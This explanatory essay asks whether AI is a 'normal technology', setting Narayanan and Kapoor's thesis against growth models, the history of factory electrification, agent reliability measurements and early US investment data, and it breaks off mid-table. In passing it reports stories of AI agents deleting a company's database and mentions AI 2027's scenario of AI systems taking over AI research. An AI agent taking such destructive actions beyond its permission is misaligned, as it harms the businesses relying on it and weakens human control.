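# Is AI still a normal technology, and can standard economic models describe it?

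## What "normal technology" claims, and the economics needed to test it

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will change economies deeply, but over several decades and with people in charge throughout, much as electricity, the car and the internet did. Its opponents expect AI systems that can do most or all human work, including designing better AI, and they think such systems would break the economic patterns of the last two centuries. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces many current disputes over AI policy to this disagreement. As an example of the second view, he cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that AI will reach recursive self-improvement by 2028, meaning that AI would do the research that produces better AI. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence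 Isn't Power* (October 2026) also discussed whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or something more ordinary.

Part of this dispute is about economics. Economists use formulas to describe how machines, workers and ideas combine to produce output, and the predictions differ greatly depending on where they include AI in the formulas.

### The thesis of April 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. They regard current AI as a tool, and think that viewing it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. They predict that, for the foreseeable future, its large economic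 and social effects will arrive slowly, over decades, and control will stay mostly with people and organisations. They prescribe treating AI as something people can and should keep control of, which they think requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category that includes electricity and the internet, and they expect its effects to be profound. Those effects can also be hard to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view, common to hopeful and fearful writers alike, of AI as something like a separate species, "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". They also consider superintelligence, which usually means an ability far above the human level at nearly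 everything, incoherent as people usually frame it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects because AI does good or harm when people use it, and a new capability goes through several stages (methods, products, early adoption, adaptation), each with its own pace, before it is widely used. They therefore say that disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough tomorrow would be no reason to abandon it. This is consistent, but it means that AI models' test scores are hardly evidence for or against their thesis. They even call the thesis "almost tautological" for readers who share their account of how technology affects society. If the thesis is only that account, growth statistics cannot refute it either. But their prediction that the effects will take decades is a forecast about the economy, so economic data can help test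 it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents its forecast as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and covers a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025. It makes no prediction about what follows that world, on the ground that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have forecast computers. By July 2026, Narayanan had added a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide had made the stronger claim that the framework would survive self-improvement too, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems and a better technical design cannot remove them. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

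*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is an odd label for the advanced AI in the essay because it comes so close to artificial general intelligence. The objection is partly about wording, but it also raises a substantive issue. If AI that capable did arrive and its effects still took decades, something other than the AI would have to be holding them back, and growth economics was built to find such constraints.

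### How capital, labour and technology make output

Economists sort the inputs to production into a few kinds. Capital covers inputs that people produce and can pile up, such as machines, buildings and computer chips. Labour is human work. Land stands for whatever nature supplies in a fixed amount, minerals and energy sources included. A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of these inputs, and the most familiar one, which leaves land out, is the Cobb-Douglas function:

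Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which captures technology and everything else that raises output without more capital or labour. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) puts that share at roughly one third in developed countries, with about two thirds going to workers.

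An economy with 8 machines, 8 workers, A equal to 1 and a equal to one third produces 8 units of output, because the cube root of 8 is 2, 8 to the power two thirds is 4, and 2 × 4 = 8. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output to 16, a property known as constant returns to scale. Doubling only the machines raises output to about 10.1, and reaching 16 by adding machines alone would take 64 of them, eight times the original number. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. It happens because each additional machine has fewer workers to go with it and so adds less output. Doubling A doubles output with no extra machines or workers.

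The same example shows who earns what. Economists usually assume that competing firms pay each input its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it would add, since a firm that paid less would lose its workers to a rival. At the start, a worker earns two thirds of a unit and a machine earns one third. With 64 machines, the wage has doubled to one and a third, and the income from each machine has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Workers still receive two thirds of the total. This result describes an equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand and nobody gains by changing plans. Trammell and Korinek caution that their models mostly assume everyone has a job, so where a model shows wages collapsing, mass unemployment might be a more realistic expectation.

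Economists treat capital and labour as separate inputs mainly because capital grows with output and labour does not. An economy that saves part of this year's output has more machines next year, but new workers take about twenty years to raise, and their numbers depend on family decisions. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised September 2025), a later version of the survey, builds most of its argument on this asymmetry. Ownership also differs, since a machine's earnings go to its owner, while workers have no owner and receive their own wages, much of which they spend on the economy's goods. AI does not fit neatly into either category, because companies build and own the data centres it runs on, but it does work that only people used to do. Some economists have therefore proposed changing the categories.

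Land is like labour because saving cannot produce more of it. Many models omit land because its share of income is small. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of less than 5%, with no appreciable rise. Land becomes important in models where machines replace workers, because it is then the main remaining input that nobody can build.

### How easily machines replace workers

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is one. If the price of machines falls by 1% relative to wages and firms respond by using 1% more machines per worker, the elasticity is one. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

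Trammell and Korinek illustrate the range with everyday goods. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody wants more of one without the other. Food and other goods have a low elasticity. When food was scarce, people spent a large part of their income on it because little else could replace it. Factory goods and handmade goods replace each other easily, so factory goods took a growing share of spending as they became plentiful. In general, the larger share of income goes to the scarcer good when the elasticity is below one, and to the more abundant good when it is above one.

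A more general formula lets the elasticity, written ε, take any constant value:

Y = [a · K^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

As ε approaches one, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. In the table, the economy starts with 8 workers and 8 machines, which produce 8 units whatever the elasticity. The number of machines then rises while the number of workers stays at 8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 64 machines | Labour share | Output with 8,000 machines | Labour share |
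|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 94% | 12.0 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 16 | 67% | 80 | 67% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 26.7 | 20% | 2,672 | 0.2% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can never pass 12 units, however many machines the economy builds, because workers are the bottleneck. Nearly all income goes to them. With perfect substitutes, output grows in step with the machines, and the labour share falls towards zero. The wage stays at two thirds of a unit even as output becomes hundreds of times larger.

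Most estimates for today's economy are near the top of the table. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report a 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at around 0.4 to 0.5. Trammell and Korinek likewise judge that the elasticity today is not above one. These estimates are based on machines that needed people to work with them, such as looms, lorries and office computers, so they reveal little about a machine that could do the whole job. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, and no estimate from past data can answer it. Economists can study the question in more detail with models that divide production into separate tasks, some for machines and some for people.

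### The record that growth models fit

Growth economics took its present form partly to explain two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957. Over the long run, output per person in industrial countries grows at a roughly constant rate, and labour's share of income stays roughly constant. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth in US output per person has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years.

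A model reproduces both facts through balanced growth, a path on which output and capital grow at the same rate. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a fixed workforce, output growth equals TFP growth plus a times the growth of capital. If capital keeps pace with output, one can write g for both growth rates, so that g = (TFP growth) + a·g, and therefore

g = (TFP growth) / (1 − a)

When a is one third, annual TFP growth of 1.33% gives output growth of 2%. Saving and investment therefore amplify the growth from technical progress by half, but without technical progress, diminishing returns would bring growth to a stop. The closer a is to one, the more growth the same technical progress yields.

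Representing automation as a rise in a, though an obvious choice, conflicts with the historical record, as slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) explain. A higher a should have raised both long-run growth and the capital share, yet both held steady through the twentieth century despite a great deal of automation. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's list of what arrived in those years, including electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and his remark that apparently none of it changed the long-run growth rate. The blog, written by the managing editor of Jones's journal, suggests that the economy may have needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

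This record is probably the best single piece of evidence that AI will behave like electricity. It covers a century and a half and several technologies that people at the time thought revolutionary. But every one of those technologies left plenty of work that only people could do, so the record is much more informative about partial automation than about machines that could do everything. It is also short compared with the longer run of history, in which Trammell and Korinek describe steady exponential growth as a recent anomaly. Growth has sped up before, when the Industrial Revolution lifted world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year.

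The two literatures also cover different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor write about the coming decades and decline to look further ahead, while Trammell and Korinek concentrate on the long run and set the transition aside. An economy could therefore follow the first account for thirty years and the second afterwards.

### Growth rates, and three terms with several meanings

Small differences in growth rates turn into large differences in income over time, because growth compounds. If income grows at a rate g per year, after n years it is (1 + g)^n times its starting level.

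| Annual growth | Years to double | Income after 15 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 15% | 5 | 8 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

Forecasts stated as doubling times are worth converting to annual growth rates. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published predictions, quotes simulations in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year, and a faster scenario in which output doubles every four years. Doubling every four years means growth of about 19% a year, almost the same as in the simulations.

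Sources differ more in their definitions than in their arithmetic, so two people who agree about the future can seem to disagree. The problem is worst for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Trammell and Korinek define it as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, gives a common definition that requires only human-level ability across "a wide range" of cognitive tasks. Some researchers have argued since 2023 that AGI already exists by that looser standard. Neither definition includes physical work. A broader definition is more useful for questions about growth, and below AGI means AI (with robots where needed) that can do essentially all economically valuable human work, except where a source uses a narrower sense.

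The term "transformative AI" originally described AI by its effect on the economy. *The Economics of p(doom)* traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 applied it to AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper treats this as a somewhat higher bar than AGI, because the AI must also prove widely useful in the economy. Economists have since used the term in other ways. Trammell and Korinek use it for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describe it by ability. They borrow the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meaning millions of systems that at least match the brightest people in virtually every field and each work 10 to 100 times faster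 than a human. A reader who thinks economic effects lag far behind abilities could accept that such systems are near but deny that transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense is near.

Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times faster than today's. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review, uses that definition and also reports Tom Davidson's, which is growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of all countries together. The two definitions roughly agree for the world, which grows at about 3% a year, but for a rich country growing at 2%, a tenfold increase gives only 20%, well short of Davidson's threshold. Theorists also use "explosion" in a mathematical sense. Trammell and Korinek distinguish growth whose rate keeps rising without limit from growth so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date. They note that physics rules out infinite output,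 and that the important question is whether an economy could follow such a path for a while before land, energy or something else stopped it.

A single forecast can meet some of these thresholds and miss others. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. They call those effects transformative. But the scenario doesn't include AGI, since people still do more than half of the cognitive work, and GDP grows at half the rate Davidson would call explosive.

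## How AI moves from capability to economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow economic effects on the four stages from a new AI method to its widespread use. At a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the stages with software development. For each stage, he gave a way to measure progress and a list of obstacles.

| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
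|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | The last steps to a finished product; unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
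| Adaptation | Software made to measure for each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

### Methods, products and early adoption

The first stage, research on AI methods, matters least to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this research is advancing as fast as the number of papers, which doubles in under two years. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades, and for most of the past ten years they have stayed with a single design, the transformer. But the forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay does not depend on slow research, so an opponent has to show that better AI would also speed up the later stages.

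Turning a method into a product is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repetition, as better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied data for better software, but this took more than twenty years because developers could expand each round of road tests only as far as safety allowed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, describes the pace of deployment cycles as the limit on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops elsewhere. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and many are reluctant to share sensitive data with AI companies, so the learning may have to be repeated in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

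Scott Alexander and the rest of the team behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability, think Narayanan and Kapoor have mistaken a weakness of past systems for a permanent limit. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team's reply to the essay, published by the AI Futures Project, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If self-driving cars took twenty years because their software needed so much data, a system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less time on the road. That seems right for driving, and it weakens the case for decades of delay wherever data is the main constraint. It is less convincing for medicine, where Narayanan notes that clinical trials often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. An AI that learned quickly might design better trials,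 but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered.

Another objection concerns the work of building products. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to the systems that recommend posts on social media, which still needed about a million lines of hand-written code around the AI model. A year later, the blogger oliviahelens replied in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that this example was already out of date, since AI now writes much of that kind of code, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The objection is fair for this one obstacle, but easier coding doesn't supply the unwritten knowledge or the permission to test on real customers.

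An AI company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is finished, whereas each factory that wanted electricity had to buy its own motors. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2025 guide that deployment is not the same as diffusion, which depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. A large part of the barrier was therefore having to choose a model from a menu, which OpenAI fixed in one release, so the example also supports the view that AI can spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly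 faster. They think it feels much faster than it is because people no longer have years of falling prices in which to get used to the technology.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also disputes which users set the pace of adoption. The original essay drew on a survey of about 50 uses of prediction software in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project argues that this evidence covers only the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast a technology spreads. Doctors who would wait years for a hospital to approve a diagnostic tool now consult chatbots on their own. In response, the guide points out that surveys of doctors count harmless uses such as transcribing dictated notes, and that only about 12% reported asking for a second opinion on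 a diagnosis in 2024. Both sides may be right about different things, since a doctor can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission but cannot alone change who may prescribe drugs or how many nurses a ward needs. Such changes belong to the fourth stage, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the slowest, mainly on evidence from a hundred years ago.

### Why electric factories took forty years

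*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in a nineteenth-century factory. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of small oilers that workers filled by hand every day. According to a History News Network account of work by the economic historian Paul David, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed.

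Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the belts still lost energy to friction, and every shaft still had to turn to run one machine. The machines also stayed where they had been placed to suit the shafts. For a large plant, electricity often wasn't cheaper either. An engineer who compared the costs in 1891 found that it was usually cheaper than steam only for factories that needed small amounts of power.

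The gains came after engineers stopped treating the motor as a substitute for the engine. From the mid-1890s, some new plants divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Later, manufacturers gave every machine its own motor. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* dates this approach, called unit drive, to the 1920s. Wires could go anywhere, so manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Narayanan and Kapoor add that workers on the production line had more autonomy, so firms needed different ways of hiring and training, which they could learn only by experiment.

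Devine's figures show how late electrification came to American factories. Electric motors supplied about a quarter of 1% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1889. Steam still supplied around 80% in 1900, but by 1929 the motors' share was 78%. Manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.3% a year in the three decades before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. It rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half by 1929. Devine considers the timing consistent with electrification, but other things also changed in those years, and the totals cannot separate their effects.

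In his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Narayanan used this history to argue against the idea that AI agents are "drop-in replacements" for workers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) He said the drop-in approach failed with electricity, and the approach that worked took 40 years to develop. He thinks AI has barely begun the same process, even in software.

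The history shows that a superior technology can disappoint when people fit it into an arrangement built for the old one. It is weaker evidence of how long AI will take, because the 40 years combine several delays. David, quoted in Faster, Please!, attributed the slow pace to owners who could not profitably scrap steam-era plants that still worked. A law firm adopting AI has much less to scrap than a cotton mill did. Electrical technology was also immature. Before 1885 most direct-current motors delivered less than one horsepower, and the young power companies often could not supply a large factory at a reasonable price. Only the remaining delay, the time people needed to find a better way to organise the work, applies directly to AI, and nobody has measured how much of the 40 years it took up.

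oliviahelens objects to the whole comparison. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI does some of the thinking, so electricity may be the wrong precedent. On this view the slowness of institutions is a fact about institutions and reveals little about AI. One practical consequence is that AI can help with its own adoption. A motor could not redraw the plan of the factory, but an AI system can propose a new workflow, write the software that connects it to old databases and teach the staff to use it. The AI 2027 authors expect AI to assist with refitting factories, and they think superintelligent systems could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the hardest obstacles are not technical. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see what the delay costs.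 Better designs would not resolve that, because the difficulty lies in getting many parties to agree. AI help should therefore shorten adaptation most where a single firm can decide for itself.

Slow organisations can also lose out to new ones. A company that starts with AI has no old habits to unlearn, just as a factory built in 1925 had no line shafts to remove. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, mentions investors who buy dental and accountancy practices to rebuild them around AI, and allows that this may turn out to be hype. In the extreme case, AI systems would own and run companies themselves. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* gives the example of an AI able to run Apple. Narayanan regards a world in which AI hires and fires people as dystopian even if the AI behaves well, and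 he wants law and policy to prevent it. His forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on governments choosing to impose limits, and on firms in every important country having to obey them.

### Reliability as a separate obstacle

Narayanan's keynote added measurements to the argument. He and his colleagues had wondered whether organisations that make little use of AI know something about its limits that AI companies don't. The most common complaint is that AI is unreliable, and standard tests hardly measure reliability. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on 70% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, so a firm could give it only the tasks it can do. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work.

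Two AI agents can have the same 70% accuracy even if one always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Narayanan, distinguishes them with a simple formula. The researchers run each task several times, take p as the share of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1, and the second, with enough runs, scores about 0.4², or 0.16.

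This is one of twelve measures, which the researchers group under four headings. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing each time it is given the same task. Robustness is whether it still works when instructions are reworded, tools fail or data formats change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is whether it avoids breaking rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long assessed equipment in a similar way.

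The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 assignments for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tried five rewordings of each instruction and made the agents' tools fail with a 20% probability.

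According to Narayanan, accuracy rose sharply over the two years, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues report moderate reliability gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They handled broken tools well but sometimes failed when a task was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Models became better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they became no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

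The headline figure may understate the progress. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left the average less room to rise. The score omits safety, where recent models broke the rules much less often. It also excludes accuracy by design, so a firm that counts finished jobs would notice more improvement than the score shows. The researchers tested each set of tasks with only one way of connecting the models to their tools. Even so, an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed repeatedly, and the models of mid-2026 were still weak on that measure.

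Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. An agent that fails one time in ten can still save a lot of work if a person reviews the result, as programmers do with AI-written code, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in an unattended refund system. Unreliability is a technical obstacle, unlike a law or a labour contract. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to train for reliability directly. If that succeeds, one of the main reasons for slow adoption would disappear without organisations having to change first.

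### Deciding, executing and delivering

Software development is a hard test for the claim that adoption is slow, because programmers have the strongest AI tools and face few regulatory barriers. In the June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into three layers: deciding (what to build and how it should behave), executing (design and coding), and delivering (testing, connecting the software to customers' systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility for the result). AI has reduced the work of executing, but they argue that the other two layers remain about as large as before.

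Narayanan estimates that execution was only about a third of the work to begin with. On that estimate, a 12-week project would include 4 weeks of execution. An AI that did that part instantly would cut the project to 8 weeks, so faster coding could at most let the team finish one and a half times as many projects in a year. If execution became eight times faster instead, the project would take 8.5 weeks, and output would rise by 41%.

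A study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, cited in AI as Normal Technology, roughly fits this pattern. With agents, developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. This evidence is suggestive, but lines of code are a poor measure of work and releases differ in size. The size of the middle layer is also uncertain, because earlier studies found that programmers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. Instant coding would multiply output by about 1.1 at the low end of that range and about 2.6 at the high end.

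Narayanan and Kapoor give different reasons why each outer layer, deciding what to build and delivering it, should still need substantial human work. Deciding what to build requires knowledge of users, markets and the firm's own priorities. AI can take over some of these decisions, but every competitor can then use it just as cheaply, so the advantage shifts to the decisions people still have to make. The computer scientist Fred Brooks made a related point forty years ago when he argued that the essential difficulty of software is specifying what it should do. Delivering requires somebody who understands the code well enough to take responsibility for it. The engineer would then resemble a crane operator, controlling the machine that does the work.

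The essay concludes that the outer layers have resisted AI for reasons other than limits in its abilities. This is the weakest step in its argument, because one of its own reasons for keeping people in the delivery layer is that today's AI is too unreliable to ship important code unchecked. If an agent tested software better than the engineers did, the remaining reason would be accountability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as something societies can choose to require through norms, liability law and regulation. AI 2027's point about aggressive adopters applies here, since a firm that skips human review could release its products sooner and at lower cost.

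For now, skipping review seems risky. In one set of records from open-source programmers, code that users accepted from an agent without supervising it or checking the code introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The programmers volunteered their data, so the figure may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor think that stories of agents deleting a company's database spread because such carelessness is unusual, and that they serve as warnings. They also admit that nobody has good data on how often people leave high-stakes work to poorly supervised AI. Without that data, we can't tell whether people are keeping control of AI.

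### Whether delay is enough

Better AI might still overcome all these obstacles. Narayanan doubts it, partly because he thinks many tasks resemble weather forecasting, where chaos limits accuracy at any level of intelligence. He and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI 2027 team accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the level of today's best humans, because forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s. oliviahelens thinks both predictions are already failing. The guide defends them on the grounds that people use AI too, so a better AI also raises the standard it has to beat. That makes the comparison harder to settle, but it matters little for growth, because a firm gains from a better forecast whether the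 improvement comes from the AI or the person using it.

Narayanan says the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity arrives. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had already conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The AI 2027 team expects self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, but says its model contains no discontinuity, only very steep growth. They compare this growth to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but not safe to ski down. A process that kept doubling for long enough could therefore break the framework without meeting Narayanan's condition.

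The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft post, uses such a process to test how much delay can achieve. He assumes AGI that covers physical work too, and supposes that the supply of these systems doubles each year. Potential output, meaning what the economy could produce if everyone used the technology fully, then doubles each year as well. Actual output lags far behind and closes half of the gap every 20 years, which comes to about 3.4% of the gap per year:

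(this year's output) = (last year's output) + 0.034 × (this year's potential − last year's output)

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.87 | 36% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.89 | 55% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 68 | 98% |

The first year would look quite ordinary, but by the fifth, output has almost tripled. In the long run, actual output settles at about 7% of potential. Because potential output doubles every year, actual output then doubles every year too, about four years behind. The lag therefore doesn't change the economy's eventual growth rate. If the gap closes continuously rather than in yearly steps, output after five years is 2.3 times its starting level instead of 2.9, and the pattern is the same.

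The formula describes an economy in which 3.4% of production is rebuilt each year to that year's full potential while everything else stands still. After five years, 84% of the economy has not changed, and the other 16% accounts for about 70% of output. AI 2027 makes this claim about aggressive adopters without the numbers. The formula also depends on the rebuilt part being able to grow much faster than the rest without needing more from the firms that have not changed.

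Growth is considerably slower under a different rule, in which firms close 3.4% of the gap each year in proportional terms, so that an economy at one thirty-second of its potential doesn't jump forward just because the gap is so large. Output after five years is only 1.4 times its starting level, and growth in the fifth year is about 12%. But growth keeps rising under this rule too, and reaches 41% in the twentieth year. Electrification fits neither rule well, since factories gained little for decades and then a great deal in a single decade. A lag can delay rapid growth, for a time that depends on the lag's form, but it does not by itself limit how fast growth eventually becomes.

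This result therefore depends on the assumption that potential output doubles. Cunningham acknowledges that limits on land, energy and minerals must eventually stop the doubling. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to stop much earlier, because they think people will remain necessary for deciding and delivering. If the whole economy worked like software as they describe it, perfect AI execution would raise potential output only once, from 1 to 1.5. With the same 20-year lag, actual output would be 8% higher after five years, and the extra growth would shrink every year. Cunningham replies that an economy with such a bottleneck does not yet have AGI, since AGI as he defines it could also do the deciding and delivering.

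## What adoption, productivity and employment data show so far

Official US statistics up to late 2026 show a huge rise in spending on data centres but only small effects on jobs and productivity. The broadest account is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They published it in November but did most of the analysis in June, so it mainly describes the economy of early 2026. They think it likely that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

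### Investment, imports and prices

Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new US data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Fed paper. In Carollo and colleagues' middle scenario, based on projects announced by May 2026, investment in these data centres exceeds $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, over 2% of GDP. Spending may already be close to that level. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year in November 2026, though the two totals may not cover the same equipment.

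The boom has added much less than this to US output, because GDP counts only what a country produces at home. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimated the effect with the Fed's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that three quarters of the increase, about 1% of GDP, went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% for American builders and manufacturers. In the model, GDP was also about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. Including the rise in AI-related share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the effect to 0.6%.

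The result depends heavily on the import share, which Carollo and colleagues put at only about half, and that would double the domestic part to roughly 0.65% of GDP. More recent trade data do not suggest that imports have become less important. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that the government's second estimate for the third quarter raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, and that their contributions to GDP growth were about equal in size. They largely cancelled out because imports count against growth.

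Supply has not kept up with demand for memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards, which have become more expensive. Prices for a group of consumer goods that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years, according to the Fed paper's figures as reported by 金融界. Software also contributed to the rise, perhaps because companies were charging for new AI features. Carollo and colleagues find that these effects are large enough to raise overall inflation, though still modest. Some gas turbines, which supply power to data centres, now take more than five years to arrive instead of two. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that US manufacturing capacity has grown almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and chips, which make up about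 3% of manufacturing output.

None of this can settle whether AI is a normal technology. Railways and fibre-optic cables also set off investment booms, and Furman's estimate covers only demand from construction and share prices, not what the finished data centres help people produce. The size of the investment is evidence of what investors expect from AI, and they could be wrong.

### How many people use AI, and how much

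Surveys disagree widely about adoption, partly because they count different things. 金融界 lists these figures from the Fed paper:

| Group | What the surveys counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
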